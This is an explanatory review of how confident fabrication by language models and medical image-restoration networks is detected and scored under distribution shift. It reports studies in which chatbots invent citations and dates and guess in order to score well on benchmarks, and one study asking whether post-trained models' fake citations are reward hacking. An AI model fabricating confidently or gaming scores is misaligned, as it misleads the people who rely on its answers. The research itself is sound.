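# Detecting confident fabrication by generative AI models under distribution shift

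## What confident fabrication is and how detection is scored

Generative models are machine-learning systems trained on large collections of examples to produce new text, images or other data. A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. An image-reconstruction network turns a blurred, noisy or incomplete scan into a sharp picture. Both sometimes invent content, and the invented part usually looks no different from the rest. Most of the literature calls this hallucination. A plainer word is fabrication, which means generated content that looks plausible but that neither the input nor the facts support.

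Researchers have developed many methods for detecting fabrications, from comparing a model's output with a trusted reference to training probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. Most of these methods need example data to build or tune, and their published scores often come from similar test data. Inputs in real use can be quite different. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model or detector and the data it is later used on. Inputs similar to the original data are in-distribution, and inputs unlike it are out-of-distribution.

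Invented citations are a familiar example of fabrication in text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek's model gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. All three were wrong, as Kalai's dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Each invented reference has a credible subject and a year, and nothing in the reference itself shows that it is false.

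Confident fabrication also occurs in medical images. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration lowered the resolution of a CT scan by a factor of four and had a neural network sharpen it again. The sharpened image shows two loops of bowel where the original shows one continuous loop, and a plaque-like structure that the original lacks. A radiologist can recognize the streaks around a metal implant as an imaging error unaided. But these two errors became clear only in a careful comparison with the original, which a hospital with only the low-resolution scan cannot make.

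### What counts as a fabrication

In both cases, one system (the generator) produces the content and something else (the detector) has to catch the error. Ground truth is the reference that determines whether the content is correct, such as the facts, a source document, or a fully measured image.

An intrinsic fabrication contradicts the input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3", although the word in the question has only one. An extrinsic fabrication is compatible with the input but goes beyond it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. It names the right author but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text does not mention.

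That addition may well be true, and definitions differ on whether it is still a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman count it as extrinsic hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues reserve the term for content that contradicts the training data or external reality. Two studies can therefore report different fabrication rates for the same text, since a checker that has only the source document will flag the 1797 claim and one with an encyclopedia may pass it. A 2026 review of work in healthcare, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, did not pool the results of its 21 sources, partly because they defined hallucination differently.

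For images, Kc and colleagues distinguish additive hallucinations, which are false structures, from subtractive ones, which are real structures that the network has removed. The second bowel loop is additive, while a lesion that the network smooths away would be subtractive and would leave nothing suspicious for the reader to see.

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic fabrication also applies to reconstructed images, with the scanner's measurements in place of the source document. The forward model describes the known physical process that turns a body into measurements, so it can predict what the scanner should have recorded if a reconstructed image were correct. If the prediction differs from the actual recording by more than the noise allows, the image contradicts its input, and the fabrication is intrinsic. However, a poor scan is often consistent with many different images.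 The feasible set contains all realistic images that would have produced the same measurements, within the noise, and two images in that set can differ by a lesion. If the network adds a false structure and the image is still in the feasible set, the fabrication is extrinsic and cannot be detected from the measurements alone.

### Three senses of "confident"

A confident fabrication shows no sign of doubt, but detectors differ in which signs of doubt they use. Some use the answer's wording, which may be flat or hedged. Others use the probability a language model assigns to each word as it generates it, which the reader normally never sees. Others compare the meanings of several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy, for example, is low when all the sampled answers mean the same thing and high when they differ.

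A model can easily word its answers confidently even when they disagree across repeated attempts at the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, and each time it gave only the date, with no hedge.

A model can also hedge in its wording while giving consistent answers. It may attach a caution to every medical answer yet give the same wrong dose each time. Answers can also agree in meaning even when each phrasing has a low probability. "Austen", "Jane Austen wrote it" and "The author was Jane Austen" share one meaning, but a model that spreads its probability over all three gives none of them a high probability. In other cases, the probability is high only at the start of the answer. A model can assign nearly all its probability to "Smith" as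 the first word of an invented reference, then produce a new title on every attempt.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested how far the measures diverge in practice, using open models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then put the questions inside other ordinary prompts and kept the cases where the answer went wrong. Llama, for instance, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when an instruction to be truthful preceded the question. The team scored the certainty of such wrong answers by the probability of the first token (a word or word fragment), by the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each score, they chose the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

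Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers were scored as high-certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the score. For Mistral-7B on the Natural Questions set, the share was 39.6% by probability and 20.0% by semantic entropy, so at least about half of the errors that looked certain by the first score looked uncertain by the second. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, semantic entropy gave the higher share, 31.2% against 28.7%. These are small models from 2024 giving answers of at most five tokens, and the percentages cover only questions the models could answer, so they should not be read as rates for current systems. Alansari and Luqman observe that detectors based on uncertainty often fail when a model is highly confident in a wrong answer. The difference between the scores matters for detection because which errors count as highly confident depends on the score the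 detector uses.

An image network produces no wording that could be hedged, but sharp edges and natural texture make its output look certain to the viewer, as confident wording does in text, whatever the network's internal uncertainty.

### Why models guess

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that this alone produces fabrications, even if the training text contains no errors. Their argument turns generation into a yes-or-no problem. Take a mixture of valid statements and random plausible errors, and try to sort one from the other. Any language model can do this sorting after a fashion: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the sorting must fail, then so must the generating. The bound is

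error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model is from a weak form of calibration, meaning agreement between its probabilities and actual frequencies. Birthdays show how it works. For a person whose birthday is missing from the training text there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Nothing in the text separates the right date from the wrong ones, so the misclassification rate is close to one half. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The bound then puts the error rate close to 1.

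A related result links fabrication to facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should fabricate at least about 20% of the birthdays it generates. Country capitals appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong.

Citations fit this second result badly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed successor to the preprint, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that most references appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, because authors publicize their work. One would therefore expect few references to appear only once and few errors, yet invented references have been a prominent problem. They suggest that a neural network stores titles poorly compared with a database, which is plausible, but they do not test it. An image network faces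 a similar gap, and because it must fill every pixel, it uses patterns from its training images where the scan carries no detail.

Later training stages could teach a language model to output "I don't know" instead, but this has only partly worked. The incentive account attributes this to how benchmarks are scored. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, while an abstention scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score however small *p* is. If each error loses *L* points, guessing has the higher expected score only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a deduction of three points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

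Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor those that make more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard on four leading models of 2025, in which the model produces two answers and abstains if they conflict. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the score with one point off per error from 0.05 to 0.28, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it. When the question offered 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as deducting three or nine points per error, all four models without the safeguard scored worse than they would have by refusing every question.

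*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to the OpenAI preprint, disputes that incentives are the root cause of hallucination. It argues that hallucination follows from the transformer architecture, the design behind nearly all current language models, and that scoring rules affect only its surface form. In a 2024 mathematical proof, summarized in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues conclude that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a question-answer database with a calculator never hallucinates if it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is of little use, but it shows that the disagreement is partly about whether a model must always answer. It doesn't show how far better scoring would reduce hallucination in a general-purpose system.

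*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a pre-registered, single-author study, is the most direct experiment on citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal, such as looking well sourced, while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi put 900 questions to open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, before and after post-training (the training stages that follow pretraining). Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training. In a separate test that changed only the prompt, asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the pretrained-only ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups in the main analysis. A control prompt that asked for an equally long answer without citations had a smaller effect.

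The incentive account predicts this rise, but the rise does not prove the account. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated on questions where fabrication is most tempting, and it was not. Post-trained models also follow instructions better, and a model that obeys a request for references it does not have will produce fakes whatever the reward was. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven" and notes that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. Post-training also reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of training on human feedback as still debated.

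### Kinds of distribution shift

New inputs are the simplest kind of shift. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text and may cause some models to err. The same problem arises when a CT network trained on images from one manufacturer's scanner receives images from another's.

Questions about rare subjects can look ordinary. A third of Naboulsi's questions concern real works with between 2 and 49 citations. The model probably has no memory of such a paper, but a request for it reads just like a request for a famous one, so a detector that flags unusual inputs has little to detect.

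A third kind of shift changes how often fabrications occur. Naboulsi cites an earlier study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's academic references were fabricated, against 18% of GPT-4's. A detector tuned on GPT-3.5's references and then used on GPT-4's would process similar text with about a third as many fabrications. A change in what users ask for, such as a new rule that every answer must cite sources, can make fabrications more common.

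Facts also change after training. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* notes that training data stop at a fixed cutoff and contain outdated information. If a journal retracts a paper after the cutoff, a model may still present it as sound, with assertive wording, high probability and perfect agreement, because that confidence was justified when training ended. Naboulsi guarded against a version of this problem by replacing 45 court opinions from 2023 or later with older ones. The newer opinions had been included by mistake in a group of questions that the models were supposed to be able to answer.

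Any of these shifts can raise the generator's fabrication rate, weaken the detector, or do both. Requests for obscure papers may lead the generator to fabricate more references, while a detector that looks up every reference in a complete index works as well as before. If a probe trained on trivia questions is instead used on legal questions that the model happens to answer well, fabrications stay rare, but the probe's alarms may be unreliable. Alansari and Luqman report that detectors based on embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, can lose performance on unfamiliar domains and on languages with little training data. There is a real risk that both the generator and the detector fail when they learned from the same source, such as one hospital's scans, because a scan unlike those is new to both. An overall accuracy figure is not enough to tell which of the two has failed.

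### How detection is scored

Most detectors give each output a score, higher when fabrication seems more likely, and flag every output above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of fabrications flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of faithful outputs flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either. Kc and colleagues describe settings from "relaxed" to "aggressive" for their image method and suggest plotting the results as a curve, as doctors do for diagnostic tests.

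AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fabrication higher than a randomly chosen faithful output. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose three fabrications score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two faithful outputs score 0.6 and 0.2. The fabrication scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The AUROC does not show where the threshold is set. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector in this example raises no false alarms. If a shift adds 0.1 to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the faithful output at 0.6 moves to 0.7, and half the faithful outputs now trigger false alarms. A study that reports only AUROC would not show this change.

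Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are fabrications. It depends on both the detector and how common fabrications are. If a detector flags 80% of fabrications and 10% of faithful outputs, its precision is about 67% when a fifth of the outputs are fabricated and about 89% when half are.

| | 20% fabricated | 50% fabricated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fabrications in total | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Fabrications flagged | 1,600 | 4,000 |
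| Fabrications missed | 400 | 1,000 |
| Faithful outputs flagged | 800 | 500 |
| Faithful outputs not flagged | 7,200 | 4,500 |
| Precision | 67% | 89% |
| Share of unflagged outputs that are fabricated | 5.3% | 18.2% |

The detector's detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC (0.85, counting ties as half) are the same in both columns by construction. Yet a person who relies on the unflagged outputs is much worse off after the shift, when more than one in six of them is fabricated, compared with about one in 19 before. Someone who monitored only precision would miss this, because precision improves from 1,600 correct flags out of 2,400 to 4,000 out of 4,500.

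Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches what happens. In an example Kalai and colleagues borrow from the statistician Philip Dawid, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for every other figure. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups predictions by stated probability, finds the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. It can be applied to a generator's confidence in its own answers or to a detector's estimate that an output is fabricated.

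A change in how often outputs are fabricated can ruin a detector's calibration by itself. Suppose the detector in the table was tuned on data in which 20% of outputs were fabricated, and at that rate it correctly reports a 67% chance of fabrication for each flagged output and 5.3% for each unflagged one. If half the outputs are fabricated instead, the true chances are 89% and 18.2%, and the expected calibration error rises from zero to about 17 percentage points.

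## Comparing generated images with reference images

A network that reconstructs medical images is easiest to check against a better image of the same object, which developers can produce in advance. They take a complete scan and reconstruct it with a conventional method to get the reference image. Then they discard part of the data, to simulate a faster scan or one with less radiation, and have the network reconstruct the image from the rest. Both images come from the same scan of the same patient, so any difference beyond noise suggests an error in the network's image.

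The data developers discard depends on the scanner. An MRI scanner records an image as a set of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and collects them line by line, so keeping one line in three makes the scan roughly three times as fast. In the CT example with the two loops of bowel, Kc and colleagues lowered the resolution of finished images. They did not add the noise and blur of a real low-resolution scan, which made the task easier than it would be in a hospital.

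The comparison can only be as reliable as the reference. If the reference comes from a separate scan, the patient may have moved between scans. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) warns that the usual scores are no longer meaningful when the reference is misaligned or has its own artifacts.

### Why whole-image scores miss small structures

The usual scores reduce the comparison to one number. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels, as 10 log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error), so higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and averages the results over the image, giving a score of 1 for identical images.

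Averaging hides small errors. Suppose a lesion fills a fraction *f* of the scanned volume, and the mean squared error inside it is *r* times the error elsewhere. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* derives the resulting change in PSNR:

|ΔPSNR| = 10 log₁₀(1 + *f*(*r* − 1))

Erasing a small but visible recent stroke with an *r* of 100 changes the PSNR by about 0.03 decibels, so a network could do this and keep almost the same score. This figure is a calculation that assumes uniform error in the rest of the brain, and nobody has measured it on real reconstructions. The change is larger when the structure fills more of the area being scored. A false structure of 20 × 20 pixels with the same *r* changes the PSNR of a 512 × 512 image by 0.6 decibels, but changes that of a 64 × 64 patch by about 10 decibels.

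Squaring also removes the sign of an error. A network that erases a bright lesion gets the same mean squared error as one that adds an equally bright false lesion, although the first error hides disease and the second falsely indicates it.

Image similarity scores can depend more on sharpness than on correctness. In *HalluGen* (2025), a diffusion model (a network that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps) restored brain scans and photographs of industrial parts. Its hallucinated images scored higher than slightly blurred correct images on PSNR, SSIM and a third measure based on neural-network features. The ranking depends on the amount of blur, but it shows that an image with invented content can still score high. The scores are also of little use for comparing very good reconstructions. SSIM is close to 1 for all of them, and *Standardized Images and Evaluation Metrics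 for Tomography* (2026) points out that such a value doesn't show where the remaining errors are or whether they form a structure.

One remedy is to compute the error region by region, as *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) does. The regions need not cover the whole image, but errors outside them are not counted.

### Hallucination maps

A reference shows where an image is wrong, but not why. Noise, an inaccurate model of the scanner and the patterns a network learned in training can all produce false structures. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, isolate the part that comes from learned patterns. They write the scan as

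*g* = *Hθ* + *n*

where *θ* is the true image, *H* the forward model, *n* the noise and *g* the measurements. Some changes to *θ* leave *Hθ* exactly as it was. Together these changes make up the null space of *H*, and the scanner cannot register them.

A scanner that records only the sum of two pixels illustrates this. If the true image is (3, 1), the reading is 4. The pseudoinverse, a standard way of undoing *H* without adding anything, spreads the reading evenly and gives (2, 2). The rest of the true image, (1, −1), sums to zero and lies in the null space. If a network returns (1, 3), the sum is also 4, so the output fits the reading perfectly, but its null-space part is (−1, 1), which has the wrong sign in both pixels. An output of (2, 4) would sum to 6, so comparing it with the reading would reveal an error.

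Bhadra and colleagues turn the two parts into two maps. Writing *H*⁺ for the pseudoinverse, *I* for the identity matrix and *θ̂* for the network's image, they define

measurement-space map = *H*⁺*Hθ̂* − *H*⁺*g*

null-space map = (*I* − *H*⁺*H*)*θ̂* − (*I* − *H*⁺*H*)*θ*

In real scanners, *H* registers some patterns so weakly that noise swamps them, and the method can count these as unmeasured too. The measurement-space map can be computed from the scan alone, but the null-space map contains *θ*, so computing it requires the true image. The null-space map also leaves out pixels where the network's own null-space part is zero. The plain pseudoinverse has no null-space part, so by this definition it never produces hallucinations, even when its image lacks a lot of real detail.

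To pick out coherent structures, the team smoothed each null-space map, kept the highest 5% of values and dropped regions smaller than 100 pixels. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image network, on 2,500 MRI images of adult brains, then tested it on 69 images of adults and 69 of children from a study of epilepsy surgery. The U-Net restored each image from a third of the data. Inside the regions flagged on its own maps, its median SSIM was 0.84 for the adults and 0.75 for the children.

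Two methods that don't learn from a training set had slightly higher medians on the children's images, which suggests that the children's brains were not simply harder to restore. One method favors images made of smooth areas with clean edges, and its median rose from 0.71 to 0.73. The other fits an untrained network with the U-Net's architecture to each scan separately, and its median rose from 0.73 to 0.76. The U-Net therefore lost the advantage that training had given it. The two groups differed in age, disease and scanner, so the test cannot show which difference was responsible. The scans were also simulated using a simplified scanner model.

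These SSIM values measure how bad the flagged regions are, not how many fabrications there are. Before the small regions drop out, the 5% cut-off selects about the same share of pixels from a good map as from a bad one, so the flagged area is a poor measure of how much a network invents. Bhadra and colleagues present the cut-off as a simple example and do not claim it is optimal. Their maps also exclude some errors that could mislead a doctor. In one adult scan, errors in the simulated measurements produced a false structure in all three reconstructions. The null-space map omitted this structure because learned patterns had not caused it, although the ordinary error map showed it.

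Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, object that null-space maps miss fabrications made while removing noise. A scanner that measures every pixel, but with noise, has no null space, yet a denoising network can still invent a structure. The measurement-space map covers this case in principle, but it compares the output with the noisy scan, so much of what it shows is the noise the network was supposed to remove. Kc and colleagues also note two practical obstacles. Developers often do not have the matrix *H* for a commercial scanner, and the standard way of splitting it can exhaust a computer's memory.

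### Scanning Fourier ring correlation

Kc and colleagues propose scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), which needs no matrix. It compares small patches of the restored image with the same patches of the reference, in five steps.

1. Cut both images into matching patches, 64 × 64 pixels for the CT images.
2. Split each patch into wave patterns with a Fourier transform, and group patterns of equal fineness. On a plot of the transform each group forms a ring.
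3. For each ring, calculate how well the two patches agree.
4. Go from coarse to fine and record the frequency at which the agreement falls below a set level, 0.5 for CT.
5. Flag the patch if this frequency is at or below a fixed alarm line.

The agreement in step 3 is a correlation:

FRC(ring) = Σ *F*₁(*q*) *F*₂*(*q*) / √(Σ |*F*₁(*q*)|² × Σ |*F*₂(*q*)|²)

Here *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, the asterisk after *F*₂ marks the complex conjugate, and each sum runs over all patterns *q* in the ring. The result is 1 if the patches have the same patterns in the same places and close to 0 if the patches are unrelated.

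Lowering the resolution by a factor of four leaves roughly the coarsest quarter of the frequencies intact, so the generated and reference patches should agree there. The finest patterns are mostly noise and would disagree even between two full scans of the same patient. Fabrications show up at the frequencies in between. In the final version, a patch triggers a flag if its agreement drops below 0.5 at a frequency under 0.33, on a scale where about 1 marks the finest detail the pixels can hold.

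The team set the alarm threshold using fabrications it had marked in five restored CT images with advice from a medical officer. These were plaque-like spots, indentations and distortions of small structures. The rule is to set the threshold just above the highest crossing frequency among the marked patches, so that all of them fall below it. This gave 0.35. The team lowered it to 0.33 because the method still caught all three types of fabrication at that value, though not every marked example.

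Patch size also affects detection. In patches of 96 × 96 pixels or more, the faithful surroundings obscured the fabrication, while patches of 32 × 32 or less produced more false alarms.

A threshold based on the highest value in a small set can shift if a single annotation changes, and annotators disagree. When two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images for *HalluGen*, their agreement was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of annotators might well have produced a different threshold.

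### The test on smooth and sharp CT images

A CT scanner's software can process the same raw data into a smooth image or a sharp one, which has crisper edges and more noise. Kc and colleagues trained two networks on smooth images from six patients and tested both on 188 smooth and 188 sharp images from a seventh patient. Each set of 188 gave 12,032 patches. The networks, SRGAN and the newer SR-WGAN, are both generative adversarial networks, each trained by competing against a second network that tries to tell restored images from real ones. SR-WGAN uses a more advanced version of this training.

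SRGAN had 451 flagged patches on the smooth images and 787 on the sharp ones, while SR-WGAN had 502 and 901. The table also includes bicubic interpolation, which enlarges an image by blending neighboring pixels without learning from data, and the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

| Method | Test images | PSNR (dB) | Hellinger distance (lower is better) | Patches flagged by sFRC |
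|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bicubic | smooth | 33.85 | 0.216 | 36.8% |
| Bicubic | sharp | 32.86 | 0.277 | 39.0% |
| SRGAN | smooth | 36.74 | 0.328 | 3.7% |
| SRGAN | sharp | 33.72 | 0.302 | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN | smooth | 39.93 | 0.259 | 4.2% |
| SR-WGAN | sharp | 36.05 | 0.242 | 7.5% |

For both networks, the unfamiliar sharp images produced over 70% more flags than the familiar ones. Both sets showed the same anatomy, so differences between patients cannot explain the increase, but the result rests on one patient. The five tuning images also came from this patient and were sharp images from the test set itself. The team therefore set the flagging threshold on unfamiliar images and applied it unchanged to familiar ones.

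The alarm line of 0.33 probably does not mean the same thing on smooth and sharp images. Bicubic interpolation has no training data, so no image can be out-of-distribution for it, yet its flagged share rose by 2.2 percentage points on the sharp images, compared with 2.8 for SRGAN and 3.3 for SR-WGAN. The networks' shares rose far more in relative terms, since bicubic interpolation started from a much higher rate. Still, some of their increase may reflect the extra noise and fine detail in sharp images, which lower the correlation even when a network has invented nothing. Kc and colleagues also varied the alarm line for SRGAN and found more flags on the sharp images across the range, so the increase is not specific to 0.33, but it could still be an effect of the image type. A stronger test would annotate fabrications separately in smooth and sharp images and check whether they cross the 0.5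 level at the same frequencies.

Bicubic interpolation has by far the highest "hallucination rate" in the table, although it only loses detail and invents no anatomy. This fits Kc and colleagues' definition, which includes removed structures. A flag can therefore mean lost detail, so the rate doesn't measure how often a network adds a false lesion.

A flagged patch is a candidate for inspection. When the team reviewed the flagged patches of four MRI test images with a medical officer, most contained an anomaly, such as a missing fold of the brain's surface. But sFRC missed several visibly wrong patches in one CT slice, flagging the same regions only in slices a little further along. In the MRI images, it missed a distorted fold that Bhadra's maps also failed to flag. At least one patch flagged in SR-WGAN's output appears to be a false alarm, and the team cannot tell whether this network has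 more flags because it fabricates more or because sFRC errs more often on its images. The team has no labeled set of fabricated and faithful patches, so it cannot report a detection rate, false-alarm rate or AUROC.

A third CT experiment shows more clearly the risk of reusing an alarm line. A recent network called PAIL rebuilt an image from 36 X-ray views instead of the full set. With the settings from the earlier CT test, an alarm line of 0.33 and patches of 64 × 64 pixels, sFRC flagged nothing. With a line of 0.50 and patches of 48 × 48, it flagged several regions, and a comparison with the reference confirmed bowel anomalies and false dark bands. Kc and colleagues expect settings to carry over to a different network when the body part, the scan and the amount of missing data stay the same. Their MRI results fit this, since the best alarm lines for two reconstruction methods were 0.16 and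 0.17, although each came from a single tuning image.

### The Hallucination Index

Tivnan and colleagues start from a different observation. A generative model can return a different image each time it runs, and if the scan is noisy, structures may come and go between runs. Their Hallucination Index therefore compares distributions of images. One distribution, *p*, contains the restorations of many noisy scans of one object. The other, *q*, contains the true image with ordinary noise added, at a level that matches the apparent noise of the restorations. Since no network has touched *q*, its hallucination is zero by definition. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two:

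*H*(*p*, *q*) = √(1 − ∫ √(*p*(*x*) *q*(*x*)) d*x*)

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

One study simulated electron-microscope images of nerve cells, made 64 noisy versions of each, and restored them with a diffusion model. More denoising steps lowered the mean squared error but raised the hallucination index. Choosing the number of steps by mean squared error alone would therefore favor the settings that produce the most hallucination.

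The calculation assumes that both distributions are Gaussian and that the noise behaves the same way throughout the image. The index also fails for models meant to produce noise-free images. For these models, the matching reference is a single exact image, so the index is always 1, however good the restoration.

Kc and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a small false structure barely affects a score for the whole image. In their MRI test, the U-Net had a third of the data and produced confirmed anomalies, yet its Hellinger distance was 0.230, compared with 0.264 for a plain reconstruction from nearly all the data. The plain image kept noise that the network may have smoothed away, which could explain part of the gap. The table shows that the distance fell for both CT networks on the unfamiliar sharp images, when it should have risen, but the values vary so much between images that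 these drops may not mean much. In one comparison, on smooth images, the distance separates invention from blur better than sFRC does. It gives bicubic interpolation a better score than both networks, which is correct if the concern is added structure. The two methods disagree partly because they measure different things.

### Recommendations for nuclear medicine

Nuclear medicine scans, such as PET, map a radioactive tracer in the body. A lower dose gives a noisier image, and neural networks are increasingly used to reduce the noise. *DREAM*, a position paper by Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), recommends combining several checks: image comparison, statistics over whole datasets, clinical tasks, and detectors trained on annotated examples.

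Xia and colleagues adapt the Hallucination Index to meet the objection about local errors. They compute it on patches, after adding noise so that the two images have the same signal-to-noise ratio in a uniform area such as the liver. In their example, a diffusion model produced clearer anatomy than a U-Net but also more false content, and its index was higher. The demonstration uses selected images, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. PET noise is not Gaussian, and one area of the liver does not represent the whole body. Nobody knows which value of the index should count as dangerous. The index also treats a false spot in the liver the same as one in the bowel, though the one in the liver is more likely to change a cancer diagnosis.

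Results from a clinical task are easier to interpret. Readers outline the lesions on the restored image and on the full-dose image, and the overlap between the outlines shows whether the network changed what they would report. False and missing lesions both reduce the overlap, but Xia and colleagues count only realistic but false additions as hallucinations and class an erased lesion as a general error. A lost lesion would raise the hallucination rate in an sFRC study but would not change a rate based on the *DREAM* definition. Xia and colleagues know of no annotated collection of hallucinations in nuclear medicine on which to train or compare detectors.

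*DREAM* identifies distribution shift, which it calls domain shift, as a major cause of hallucination. For instance, if lesions in the training scans were often in the liver, a network may add one to a healthy liver. A paired test can reveal this only if the test patients differ from the training patients in the relevant way.

### When there is no reference

All these comparisons except the measurement-space map need a reference, which is usually unavailable in normal use. A hospital uses a restoration network to avoid doing the full scan. For this reason, Kc and colleagues accept that sFRC cannot check images during use. For some tasks, references are rare even during development. To correct for movement in MRI, for example, developers need one scan of a patient lying still and another of the same patient moving. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection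 and Correction* (Safari, Eidex and colleagues, 2025) describes such pairs as difficult and expensive to collect.

A paired test therefore measures a network only on the scanners and patients that its developers had. If the hospital later buys a new scanner or begins to treat children, the old flag rate may no longer apply, and the routine images will not show whether it does. The hospital could repeat the test by taking an occasional full scan and discarding part of the data. The full scan takes extra scanner time in MRI and exposes the patient to extra radiation in CT and PET, and the test would not reveal a fabrication in a patient who had only the fast scan.

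## Checking claims in generated text against sources

Text is easier to check than a medical image in one respect, because anyone can look up a claim about a published paper or a court case while the model is in use. The usual procedure is to split the answer into single claims, search for evidence on each, judge whether the evidence supports it, and calculate the share of unsupported claims. Language models now do most of this work, and they make mistakes at every step.

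Suppose someone asks a chatbot about SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which o4-mini often guessed. The chatbot answers: "SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, has 4,326 questions. Each has a single short answer, and many of the answers change over time." This answer contains four claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "Each" in the second sentence becomes "Each SimpleQA question".

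| Claim | Evidence from the SimpleQA paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues published SimpleQA in 2024 | Authors and date match | Supported |
| SimpleQA has 4,326 questions | Number matches | Supported |
| Each SimpleQA question has a single short answer | The design requires this | Supported |
| Many SimpleQA answers change over time | The design rules this out | Contradicted |

One claim in four fails, so the fabrication rate is 25%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar false claim about SimpleQA to show how a model can cite the right paper but misstate its content.

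The rate for the same answer can also change with the search results, the treatment of undecided claims and the way the answer is split. If the search returns only a short extract with the authors, the year and the number of questions, the last two claims remain undecided. Counting them as unsupported gives a rate of 50%, while leaving them out gives 0%. A splitter that keeps the second sentence whole produces three claims, one of them partly false, which gives a rate of 33%.

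The rate also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a model can improve it by making fewer and safer claims. Fan and colleagues try to limit this by drawing at most five claims at random from each answer. That evens out the number of claims, but a model that sticks to easy facts still has an advantage.

### From search snippets to full text

The procedure comes from FActScore (2023), which breaks a text into single facts and checks each one. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a comparison of fabrication checkers, describes a dataset of biographies whose creators used the FActScore procedure with Wikipedia as the source. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE (2024), searches Google instead. For each claim, a language model writes a query, reads the results and writes another query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

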